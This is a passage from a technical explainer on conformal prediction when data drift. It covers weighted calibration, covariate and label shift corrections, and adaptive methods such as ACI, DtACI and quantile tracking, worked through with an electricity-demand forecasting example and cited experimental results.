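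The table applies these formulas to the operator, with a 90% target, a long record and ε = 0.0002. The last column assumes that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 58 megawatts, as before, and ignores sampling noise.

| ρ | Bound under steady drift (points) | Steps after a break until the bound is 2 points | Effective sample size | Interval on either side of the forecast, without drift (MW) |
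|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 40 | 3,911 | 1,999 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 390 | 199 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 77 | 39 | 113 |
| 0.92 | 0.5 | 47 | 24 | 134 |
| 0.90 | 0.4 | 38 | 19 | infinite |

A value of about 0.99 looks sensible here, but the best value depends on the rate of drift, which the operator doesn't know. Barber and colleagues leave open which weights are optimal, but they argue that users need only a qualitative idea of the drift, because decaying weights will probably keep the gap small whenever the change is gradual. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026), which weights past test results to choose between models, gives a single bound with one term for drift and another for noise that grows as the weights concentrate on fewer cases.

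A simpler option is to weight the last m cases equally and ignore the rest. The noise in q then shrinks like 1/√m. If the distribution changes smoothly over a record of T cases, the drift inside the window grows like m/T. The two are equal when m is about T^(2/3), which leaves a coverage error of order T^(−1/3). According to *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026), no conformal method can beat that rate for this kind of drift, so a record a thousand times as long reduces the error only tenfold.

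The choice between a window and decaying weights may matter less than how far back they reach. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) compares the two for making robust decisions from drifting data, which is a different problem from conformal prediction. Under linear drift, a window of s cases performs exactly as well as decaying weights with ρ = 1 − 2/(s + 1), so a window of 199 cases matches ρ = 0.99. The method in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses a drift detector instead of a fixed window to select which past cases stay in the calibration set.

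### Tests on simulated and real data

Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on simulated records of 2,000 cases, in which the outcome was a linear function of four inputs plus noise. In one simulation the coefficients changed abruptly after 500 and 1,500 cases, and in another they changed slightly at every step. They also tested the weights on 3,444 half-hourly morning readings from the Australian electricity record, and on a shuffled copy of those readings. The table gives average coverage, with the average interval width in brackets.

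| Data | No weights | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no change | 90.0% (3.31) | 90.7% (3.39) | 90.7% (3.42) |
| Simulation, two breaks | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
| Simulation, steady drift | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% (0.639) | 90.8% (0.652) | 90.8% (0.663) |

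On the electricity data, weighting the errors recovered 3.8 of the 4.8 percentage points of missing coverage and made the intervals 7% wider. Where nothing had changed, weighting made the intervals about 2% wider, a small drawback given the protection it offers against drift.

Weights can also depend on similarity instead of time. Barber and colleagues tested this on the 2020 US election, using eastern counties as past cases for the rest of the country. They gave more weight to counties whose 2016 population resembled that of the county being forecast, and set how quickly the weights fell with dissimilarity so that the effective sample size was 100. Coverage rose from 74.3% to 82.0%, and to 84.0% when the model also used the weights.

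That is still 6 points short of the target. Small samples are unlikely to explain the gap, because an effective sample size of 100 gives coverage a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The weighting relies on the assumption that counties with similar demographics shift their votes in similar ways, but some western counties may have moved differently from eastern counties with the same ages, incomes and ethnic make-up. Weighting can't correct for that, because every error it uses comes from an eastern county. Some western counties may also have no close match in the east.

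The 2016 figures count as fixed weights because they were available before anyone voted in 2020. If the weights depend on the data, the bound needs distances conditional on the weights. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) weights past cases by their similarity to the present. It notes that nobody can compute those distances from a single stream of data, and it does not prove a limit on them for its own weights.

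### Models that also favour recent data

Weighting the errors makes the intervals better reflect how inaccurate the model is now, but it doesn't improve the model. After a break, ordinary least squares fits one set of coefficients to both old and new data, and they suit neither. The recent errors are large, so q is large. A regression that gives more weight to recent cases follows the new coefficients, and its errors shrink. In the simulation with two breaks, this cut the average width from 6.83 to 4.13 while coverage rose. Under steady drift the width was 3.45, compared with 3.29 for a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. For a while after each break, the weighted model's intervals were wider than necessary, because the model was already accurate for new cases but q still reflected its large errors on old ones.

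With split conformal prediction, the user can favour recent data in training without further adjustment, because the model is not trained on the calibration cases. Barber and colleagues ran these tests with full conformal prediction, which fits the model to the past cases and the new case together. A regression that favours recent data then gives the new case the most influence on the fit, so the model's error on that case is not comparable with its errors on the past cases, even if the data are exchangeable.

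Barber and colleagues solve this by actually making the swap, which is only hypothetical in the proof. Before fitting the model, the procedure draws one position at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and exchanges the time labels of the case in that position and the new case. If it draws day 212, the regression treats tomorrow as day 212 and day 212 as tomorrow. If it draws the last position, nothing changes. Swapping one pair among thousands of cases will usually make little difference to the model, but it could do serious damage if the model relies mainly on the latest outcome. They leave that problem to future work.

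*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) avoids both the split and the swap for models that update continually. The current model scores each new case, which then joins the training data. To decide whether a candidate outcome belongs in the prediction set, the method compares it with every past case, each time using the model as it stood when that case arrived. For exchangeable data, this guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target, but the guarantee moves closer to 90% if the model is stable. The paper also extends the result to mild drift.

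### Weights for a known kind of change

Fixed weights express a guess about which past cases are relevant. A user who knows how the distribution of the inputs has changed can calculate the right weights. Under covariate shift, where P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not, the weight of a case with input x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which says how much more common that input has become. Tibshirani and colleagues proved that these weights restore the full guarantee of at least 1 − α.

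The proof again uses the bag of n + 1 cases whose order is unknown. The probability that case i is the new one is proportional to p_new(xᵢ) times the product of p_old for all the other cases. The product of p_old for every case is the same whichever one is new, so we can divide by it, which leaves w(xᵢ). The chance that each case is the new one is therefore known, though no longer equal for all cases, and the weighted quantile uses those chances.

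Suppose 10 of the operator's 100 calibration days were hot and 90 were mild, in line with the old climate, but 40% of days next summer will be hot. Each hot day gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each mild day gets 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Suppose also that errors on mild days never exceed 70 megawatts, and that the errors on the ten hot days were 75, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 160 and 200 megawatts.

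Without weights, q is the 91st smallest error, or 75. That covers every mild day but only about one hot day in eleven, so coverage next summer would be about 64%. With weights, the past days have a total weight of 100, 60 of it from the mild days. If tomorrow is hot, it adds 4, and q must cover 90% of 104, or 93.6. The mild days and nine of the hot days together reach 96, so q is 160. If tomorrow is mild, q is 140. It depends on tomorrow's weather because the new case's weight does, unlike with fixed weights. Coverage over the summer is then about 93%, but the effective sample size falls from 100 to 50.

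The ratio is rarely known, though it can be when, for example, the user's own system chose the new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs, labeled 0, from new inputs, labeled 1. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is p/(1 − p). This requires a sample of new inputs but not their outcomes.

A test of the method used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs, and created a shift by resampling the test cases. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from split to split than in the unshifted data. With the true weights, the smaller effective sample size explained all of the extra variation. In about 2% of cases, one type of classifier gave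 an input a 100% probability of being new, which would have made its weight infinite. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 prevented this.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) that a similar correction works for label shift. The weight is a label's new frequency divided by its old frequency. The new case's label is unknown, so the method tries each possible label with that label's weight, and the threshold can differ between labels.

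These weights are easier to estimate because there is only one per class. Suppose 10% of patients at the clinic that predicts influenza from symptoms used to have influenza, and its classifier flags 80% of influenza patients and 10% of the others. During an epidemic, the classifier flags 38% of all patients. If a fraction π now has influenza, then 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.38, so π is 40%. The weights are therefore 4 for influenza and 2/3 for everything else, and the clinic can calculate them without any confirmed diagnoses from the epidemic. In a test on wine-quality ratings, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the true weights gave coverage close to the target and that estimated weights did slightly worse.

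Another method calibrates each label separately and needs no weights. Under label shift, influenza patients in the epidemic are exchangeable with earlier influenza patients, so coverage for each label stays at 90% however the label frequencies change. The prediction sets tend to be larger, and every label needs enough calibration cases of its own.

Likelihood-ratio weights require stronger assumptions than fixed weights do. One is that only the inputs, or only the frequencies of the outcomes, have changed. If households have also installed solar panels, the operator can correct for the hotter summer, but the past errors will still reflect an outdated relation between temperature and demand. Another is that everything in the new data could have occurred in the old data, since weighting cannot supply errors for temperatures that the record never reached. Barber and Tibshirani describe both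 approaches as ways to assign probabilities to the items in the bag. Likelihood ratios give the true probabilities if their assumptions hold, while fixed weights give an approximation, and the total variation distances bound the resulting loss of coverage.

### When there are many inputs

Small changes in many inputs can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, and each mean shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in a plot of any single input. With 5 inputs, 10,000 weighted calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 6,400. With 20 inputs it is about 1,650, and with 100 it is about 1, because a few cases hold nearly all the weight.

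This loss of precision happens even if the user knows the ratio exactly. Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that a loss of this kind is intrinsic to the shift. Estimating the ratio adds error. With 100 inputs, a flexible classifier can find chance differences between the old and new samples, and it will assign extreme weights because of them.

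*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) finds that likelihood-ratio weights recover marginal coverage in moderately sized simulations, with 5 to 20 inputs whose spread had changed by 20%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes two methods that estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating two complicated distributions and dividing one by the other.

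For harder cases, *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) caps the weights. The cap stops a handful of past cases from determining q, but it introduces a bias because it gives too little weight to the cases most like the new data. Wang and Goel correct for the bias by aiming slightly above the target, by an amount they can estimate from the data.

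*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the ratio. It replaces the single number q with a function h(x), fitted by quantile regression with a penalty that pulls h towards a multiple of the true ratio. The penalty can be computed from two ordinary averages, without knowing the ratio w. The average of (h − w)² over the old inputs expands to the average of h², minus twice the average of wh, plus a constant, and the average of wh over the old inputs equals the average of h over the new ones. The resulting sets have the right coverage on the new data up to a small error, provided the functions allowed for h include the true ratio. The method outperformed existing ones on a dataset of community crime rates and on an image-classification task.

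All of this work still assumes that P(Y | X) stays the same. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a diagnostic for that assumption. Estimating the ratio also requires a sample of new inputs, which an operator trying to forecast tomorrow doesn't have on the first morning of an unusual summer.

### Preparing for the worst case

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) assumes only a limit on the size of the shift. It makes q large enough for the worst distribution of scores within a chosen distance r of the old one. One distance it allows is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² over the old data, where w is the likelihood ratio of the scores.

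The worst case has a simple form. If a threshold covers a fraction β of the old scores, it covers at least

β − √(2rβ(1 − β))

of the new ones, for any shift of size r or less. The user sets this expression equal to 90%, solves for β, and takes the ordinary quantile of the old scores at that higher level.

If the standard deviation of the operator's errors rises by 20%, the divergence is about 0.057, and coverage from the original interval falls to 83%. Protection against every shift of that size requires β = 96.3%, which widens the interval from 96 to 122 megawatts on either side. An operator who knew exactly how the errors would change would need 115. The extra 7 megawatts are a modest increase, and they protect the operator without requiring knowledge of what kind of change will occur. If no change occurs, however, the interval is 27% wider than necessary.

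The user still has to choose r. Cauchois and colleagues search the existing data for large groups of cases with similar inputs where the intervals miss the outcome too often, and set r so that the intervals contain the outcome in 90% of cases in those groups too. This method assumes that the future will differ from the past no more than parts of the past differ from one another. They describe it as well motivated but heuristic.

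If the standard deviation doubles, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and no choice of r gives a guarantee. Even with r = 0.5, which widens the interval to 154 megawatts on either side, coverage would fall to 81%.

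## Can a forecaster correct its intervals as errors come in?

Weights and worst-case intervals both require the user to judge in advance how the data might drift. The grid operator also learns every evening whether the day's interval contained the actual demand. Six misses in two weeks are good evidence that the intervals are too narrow, whatever the cause. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which uses this feedback to widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each success.

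The user still asks for a fixed miss rate α, such as 0.1, but the method works with a second number, α_t, that changes over time. The interval for forecast t reaches as far as the 1 − α_t quantile of the past errors, so a smaller α_t gives a wider interval. Once the outcome arrives, the method computes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the user picks. For a 90% target, a miss lowers α_t by 0.9γ and a success raises it by 0.1γ. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, and α_t stays level if exactly one forecast in ten misses.

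### Why long-run coverage reaches the target

The proof uses no probability.

1. If α_t falls below 0, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so α_t goes up. If α_t rises above 1, the method returns an empty set, which must miss, so α_t goes down. A single step is always smaller than γ, so α_t never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − m), where m is the number of misses.
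3. Rearranging, m/T − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). By step 1, the right-hand side is at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT) in size, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The argument holds for every sequence of outcomes, so the long-run miss rate approaches α even if an adversary sees each interval before choosing the outcome.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 and started from α₁ = α = 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate may still be 18.1 percentage points off target, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 28.1%. The bound takes 18,100 forecasts to fall to one percentage point, about a year of half-hourly forecasts or fifty years of daily ones.

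Most of that slack allows for too few misses. Since α_t cannot fall below −0.005, step 3 limits the misses to αT + 21, so the operator can have at most 121 in the first 1,000 forecasts, a rate of 12.1%. The limit holds because enough misses make the interval infinite. If α_t starts at 0.1, each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so 22 misses in a row leave it at 0.001 and a 23rd makes the next interval infinite.

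### A sudden break, day by day

With γ = 0.005 very little changes in a week, so the table uses γ = 0.05. The operator has a long record of old errors from the same normal distribution as before and, for simplicity, does not add new ones to it. The errors in the table are invented, and their standard deviation doubles after day 1.

| Day | α_t | Interval on either side (MW) | Actual error (MW) | Result | Next α_t |
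|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 96 | 40 | covered | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 95 | 130 | miss | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 110 | 170 | miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 142 | 60 | covered | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 136 | 155 | miss | −0.025 |
| 6–10 | −0.025 to −0.005 | infinite | any | covered | 0.000 |

Two misses widen the interval by half. A third makes it infinite for five days. α_t then returns to 0, and the interval extends to the largest error on record.

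With γ = 0.005, the same five days would lower α_t only to 0.0875, and the interval would grow from 96 to 100 megawatts. At that pace, coverage would take roughly 85 forecasts to recover from 59% to 80%. Coverage will recover faster if the operator adds new errors to the record as they arrive, because the quantiles themselves will then rise.

### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock prices. They predicted each day's volatility, defined as the square of the stock's percentage change since the previous day. They used GARCH(1,1), a standard financial model in which today's expected volatility depends on yesterday's actual and expected values, and refitted it every day to the last 1,250 trading days (about five years). The score was the absolute error divided by the predicted volatility. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with α_t fixed at 0.1.

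Over a moving window of 500 trading days, ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if each miss were independent and had a 10% chance of occurring. With α_t fixed, coverage moved far from the target for long periods. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%.

The main results show four of the 12 stocks and indices examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. These four therefore overstate how much ACI would improve on the fixed method for a typical stock, although ACI performed well on all 12. Measuring coverage over a 500-day window also hides short failures, because ten misses in a row lower it by only two percentage points.

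ACI's coverage swung much further from 90% when the score was the plain absolute error than when that error was divided by the predicted volatility. Volatility forecasts tend to have larger errors in turbulent markets, so the distribution of plain errors shifts with the market, and ACI has to keep adjusting α_t to follow it. Dividing by the predicted volatility removes most of that shift beforehand.

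They also simulated the 2020 US election night, with 3,111 counties reporting by time zone from east to west. The fixed method lost coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90% throughout. In a similar experiment by Barber and colleagues, every past error came from an eastern county, and weighting by population left a coverage gap of several points. In this simulation, ACI could adjust to western results as they came in during the night.

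### Choosing the step size

With a large γ, the method reacts quickly to drift but also to random variation in the errors. The table assumes a 90% target and an ideal case with no drift, where the true miss rate always equals α_t. The third column gives the standard deviation of the true coverage around 90%. All of this variation comes from the method's adjustments.

| γ | Forecasts until half of an error in α_t is gone | Variation in coverage without drift (points) | Misses in a row until the interval is infinite | Bound on the long-run deviation |
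|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.7 | 112 | 901/T |
| 0.005 | 138 | 1.5 | 23 | 181/T |
| 0.02 | 34 | 3.0 | 6 | 46/T |
| 0.05 | 14 | 4.7 | 3 | 19/T |

The formal bound improves as γ grows, even though the intervals become more erratic, so it is a poor guide to choosing γ. Gibbs and Candès give a better guide for a simplified model in which the environment moves randomly between states and the record of past errors is fixed. Let D be the average change, from one forecast to the next, in the value of α_t that would give exactly 90% coverage. Their bound on the average squared coverage error has one term that grows like D/γ, due to slow reaction, and another that grows like γ, due to noise. The best compromise between the two is γ = √(2D).

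By this formula, γ = 0.005 suits an ideal value that moves by 0.0000125 per forecast, or 0.0125 over a thousand forecasts. If it moves sixteen times as fast, γ should be 0.02. The operator doesn't know D, which may change from one year to the next. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because α_t then looked fairly stable but still adapted to the shifts in their data.

### Running several step sizes at once

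A forecaster can avoid choosing a single step size by running several copies of ACI in parallel. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) use eight copies, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. Their method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), builds one interval from a weighted average of the eight values of α_t.

The weights depend on how well each copy has done recently. After each outcome, the method finds the largest level whose interval would still have contained it. For a 90% target, a copy below that level had an unnecessarily wide interval and receives a loss of 0.1 times the difference. A copy above it missed the outcome and receives a loss of 0.9 times the difference. Copies with larger losses get less weight, but at every step the method also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all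 copies, so a copy that has done badly for years can regain influence soon after conditions change.

The guarantee covers shorter periods than ACI's does. Over any stretch of a length chosen in advance (Gibbs and Candès used 500 forecasts), the average loss is close to that of the ideal moving level, with a gap that depends on the length of the stretch and on how far that level moved. The tradeoff is that the long-run miss rate need not converge exactly to α. It does converge if two tuning constants shrink to zero, but Gibbs and Candès advise against this because the method then adapts less and less to recent data. In their examples, the remaining bias was too small to matter in practice.

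On a simulated series whose jumps were small, then twenty times larger, then small again, DtACI raised its step size when the jumps grew and lowered it when they shrank. An earlier method that judged the copies on their entire history was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. On four stocks, DtACI kept local coverage near 90% with either score, using the same settings. The researchers also grouped the forecasts by the value of α_t to check whether intervals that were too wide were making up for others that were too narrow. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups.

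### Adjusting the width directly

All these versions of ACI choose a quantile of past errors, which works poorly when the new errors are much larger than the old ones. After the operator's standard deviation doubles, the right interval is 192 megawatts on either side, which is the 99.9% quantile of the old errors, so the ideal α_t is 0.001. With γ = 0.005, one miss then lowers α_t to −0.0035, which makes the next seven intervals infinite.

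Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the same kind of update to the width itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

They call this quantile tracking. The step size η is now in the units of the outcome, and they usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent error. With η = 15 megawatts, a miss widens the operator's interval by 13.5 megawatts on either side, and a success narrows it by 1.5. Over the first five days in the table above, the interval would have grown from 96 to 133.5 megawatts on either side. The operator would still have had three misses, but no interval would have been infinite. If no error exceeds b, the miss rate over T forecasts is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α, and the user doesn't need to know b to run the method.

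A test on Amazon's stock price, using a large step size, compared quantile tracking with a version of ACI that replaced infinite intervals with the largest error so far. Coverage was almost the same. With one of the four forecasting models, a neural network, ACI's intervals were 63% wider on average, and its longest run of misses was 21, compared with 9 for tracking. With two simpler models, ACI's and tracking's average widths were within about 11% of each other.

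Quantile tracking is the first part of a larger design based on the PID controller, a tool from control engineering (used in thermostats, for example) that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the expected change. The second part adjusts q by an amount that depends on how far the total number of misses so far is above or below target. This amount grows without limit as the excess approaches a threshold, so the interval eventually becomes wide enough to cover any outcome, and the long-run guarantee holds even if the errors have no upper bound.

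The third part is a second model that forecasts the next error quantile. It can help when the first model makes predictable mistakes. On the Australian electricity record, the first model was a neural network retrained only once a day, and the second model learned how the network's errors varied with the time of day. ACI and the full controller both covered 90% of outcomes. The controller's median interval width was 0.175, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. ACI's was 0.426, and more than a tenth of its intervals were infinite.

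They also applied the controller to the official US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, with a coverage target of 80%. During ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official intervals missed eight times. The controller missed three times, because its second model used the errors of the same forecasts in other states. Over the full two years, the official intervals covered 82% of outcomes, which already met the target. The controller covered 86%, but its intervals were 37% wider on average.

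If the errors have no predictable pattern, the second model adds noise and makes coverage less stable. The controller also has more constants to set than ACI, and Angelopoulos and colleagues chose them by rules of thumb.

### Copies with limited lifetimes

DtACI requires the user to specify the length of time over which performance matters. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that covers all lengths at once. It starts a new copy of a width-tracking method at every forecast and runs each copy for a limited time, proportional to the largest power of 2 that divides the forecast's number. The copy that starts at forecast 12 runs a quarter as long as the one that starts at forecast 16. At any moment there are newer copies that have used only recent data and older ones that have used more, and the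 method averages their widths, weighted according to their recent losses. Each copy also reduces its step size as its past adjustments add up.

Over a period of k forecasts within a record of T, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed width by at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the largest possible error, which the user has to know. This rate is close to the best possible, but the constant is so large that for a series of 120 forecasts, the length used in the tests, the bound exceeds any loss the method could realistically suffer. The coverage guarantee is also weaker, since it applies to a randomized variant of the method and depends on how smoothly the weights change.

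The main evidence for the method is therefore its measured performance. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested it on 5,111 time series from business, finance, demographics and other fields. The table shows results for the 4,227 daily series, with a 90% coverage target and two forecasting models. One model uses boosted trees, and the other, Prophet, fits trends and seasonal patterns. Interval widths are on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-window columns give the largest deviation of coverage from the target over any 20 consecutive forecasts, averaged over all series.

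| Method | Trees: coverage (%) | Width | Worst window (points) | Prophet: coverage (%) | Width | Worst window (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 76.9 | 0.184 | 46.6 | 59.9 | 0.349 | 61.4 |
| Decaying weights | 81.8 | 0.183 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 0.356 | 55.9 |
| DtACI | 84.6 | 0.169 | 30.8 | 76.7 | 0.344 | 39.7 |
| DtACI applied to the width | 87.5 | 0.169 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 0.352 | 21.0 |
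| One copy, shrinking steps | 87.3 | 0.173 | 24.6 | 86.2 | 0.354 | 22.0 |
| Copies with limited lifetimes | 86.9 | 0.162 | 21.3 | 86.7 | 0.349 | 17.2 |

For Prophet, adjusting the width instead of the quantile level raised DtACI's coverage by about 10 percentage points. By comparison, limited lifetimes added little to overall coverage, but they improved coverage in the worst windows. Some of the remaining error in those windows is due to chance. Even if each forecast independently had a 10% chance of missing, a series of 120 forecasts would usually contain a window of 20 with four or five misses, a miss rate 10 to 15 points above the expected 10%.

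A third model, ARIMA, was much more accurate on these series, and ordinary split conformal prediction already covered 89.6% of outcomes with it. However, the worst windows for split conformal prediction were still about 5 points further from the target coverage than the worst windows for the new method.

### Shrinking steps

When nothing drifts, a constant step size keeps the interval width changing needlessly, so it never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the model is fixed, quantile tracking with a constant step will have 0% true coverage infinitely often, and 100% infinitely often. The theorem does not limit how rare these moments are, and with a small step they may be extremely rare.

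A forecaster can let the step size shrink over time, slightly faster than 1/√t. On stable data, the width converges to the correct quantile, and coverage converges to the target at each forecast, not only on average. On arbitrary data, the long-run miss rate still converges to α, but slightly slower than 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a fixed step size.

The drawback is that the interval adapts slowly when a long stable period ends. Suppose the operator starts with η = 15 megawatts and shrinks it in proportion to t^(−0.6). By forecast 1,000, η is 0.24. If the standard deviation of the errors then doubles, the interval must widen by another 96 megawatts on either side, but at first it grows by only about 0.07 per forecast. The paper's method therefore lets the user reset η to a larger value after a suspected shift, although the user has to notice the shift. Long-run coverage still converges as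 long as resets become rare relative to the number of forecasts and η doesn't shrink too fast between them.

### Methods without a step size

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, remove the step size by treating the problem as a series of bets. The method keeps an imaginary sum of money W, which starts at 1, and an estimate λ_t of the miss rate, equal to the number of misses so far plus one half, divided by t. The interval extends on either side of the forecast by

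W(λ_t − α)/(α(1 − α)).

The method multiplies W by λ_t/α after a miss and by (1 − λ_t)/(1 − α) after a success. Because W changes by multiplication, the interval can reach the right scale quickly from any starting point. If the operator's first few errors are all 40 megawatts, the first four intervals extend 4, 36, 306 and 41 megawatts on either side. When λ_t falls below α, the formula gives a negative number and the method returns an empty set.

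The guarantee holds even if the errors grow over time, as fast as any fixed power of t. If the operator's errors never exceed 500 megawatts, the long-run miss rate is within 7.2 points of a 10% target after 1,000 forecasts and within 2.1 points after 10,000. For ACI with γ = 0.005, it is within 18.1 and 1.8 points, respectively.

On ten years of American Express share prices, with a 95% target, the new method covered 93.2% of outcomes with an average width of 14.8. Another method that adjusts its width by betting covered 92.0% with an average width of 16.9, and its longest run of misses was 15, compared with 4 for the new method. DtACI covered 95.6%, but more than a tenth of its intervals were infinite. A width-tracking method with shrinking steps covered 94.8% with an average width of 16.4, but Liu and colleagues chose its step size with hindsight. The new method's intervals were narrower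 on average, but its coverage was almost 2 points below the target, and the average counts its empty sets as zero. Varying the target allows a fairer comparison of widths at the same achieved coverage. The new method also had the smallest average width in that comparison, at coverage levels from 75% to 95%.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proposes a more conservative method, which uses ordinary split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the number of misses is about to leave a range the user has set. If this range grows at least as fast as √T, the method matches split conformal prediction on stable data up to a constant factor. A tighter range makes coverage vary more from one forecast to the next.

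## What does correct coverage on average leave out?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) and its successors reach their target long-run coverage on any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster can also reach a 90% target without looking at the data, by giving an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty set on the tenth. The number of misses is always within one of the ideal number, a tighter guarantee than ACI's, but the grid operator learns nothing about tomorrow's demand. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, call this cheating and point out that requiring only long-run coverage cannot exclude it.

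A limit on average width would exclude this forecaster. Requiring correct coverage at each width it uses would also exclude it, since the infinite intervals cover 100% of outcomes and the empty sets cover none. The operator could also check the probability of coverage each morning, given everything known by then. For this forecaster, that probability is always 100% or 0%, never close to 90%.

A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage on every kind of day with useless forecasts. Suppose that each morning the forecaster randomly issues either an empty set, with 10% probability, or a set containing every possible outcome. Coverage is then exactly 90% on calm days, stormy days and all other days. Vovk (2012) makes this observation in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and also shows that any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible input, without assumptions about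 the data, must be almost as uninformative.

### Why coverage for every kind of case is impossible

Prediction intervals can cover 90% of outcomes overall but only 50% on stormy days, if one day in ten is stormy and the intervals cover 94.4% of outcomes on the other days.

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which the failure comes from making the prediction region as small as possible. The input and the outcome are independent standard normal variables, so the input carries no information about the outcome, and the sensible 90% interval is always −1.645 to 1.645. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the input-outcome pairs is a disc of radius 2.15. A forecaster who uses the disc covers 97% of outcomes when the input is 0, 56% when it is 2, and none when it is more than 2.15 from 0, because the prediction set is then empty.

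Both papers prove that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input while keeping its intervals finite. Here is the argument for an operator who has data from 1,000 past days and uses temperature as the input.

1. Suppose that at 31.4 degrees the method gives a finite interval with a probability clearly above 10%.
2. Take a range of temperatures around 31.4 so narrow that a day has only a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside it. The chance that any of the 1,000 past days did so is at most 0.1%.
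3. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only inside this range, where demand can fall anywhere between two enormously distant values.
4. The operator's records look the same in both worlds with a probability of at least 99.9%. The method therefore gives finite intervals about as often in the second world, where they nearly always miss.
5. The miss rate inside the range is then above 10% in the second world, which breaks the guarantee.

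So at almost every temperature, the interval must be infinite with probability at least 90%. The forecaster who draws lots shows that this minimum cannot be raised. When the forecast is a set of labels, the same argument implies that the set must contain each possible label with probability at least 90%, so with ten possible labels it contains at least nine on average.

The proof relies on the requirement that the guarantee hold for every distribution, however strange. If the operator assumes that demand at 31.3 and 31.5 degrees resembles demand at 31.4, days with similar temperatures become informative. Under regularity conditions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman construct intervals whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the record grows. The impossibility result also does not apply to an input value that occurs repeatedly, such as "Sunday", because the method can calibrate on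 Sundays alone.

A natural compromise is to demand 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to use an interval with 99% overall coverage. It misses 1% of the time, so even if every miss falls in one group with a tenth of the cases, that group still has 90% coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every such group and every distribution. With the operator's normally distributed errors, the interval has to extend 150 megawatts on either side of the forecast instead of 96, even if the errors are equally large on all kinds of day. If the guarantee must hold for groups as small as a hundredth of all cases, the interval has to extend 192 megawatts on either side.

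### Groups that the user chooses

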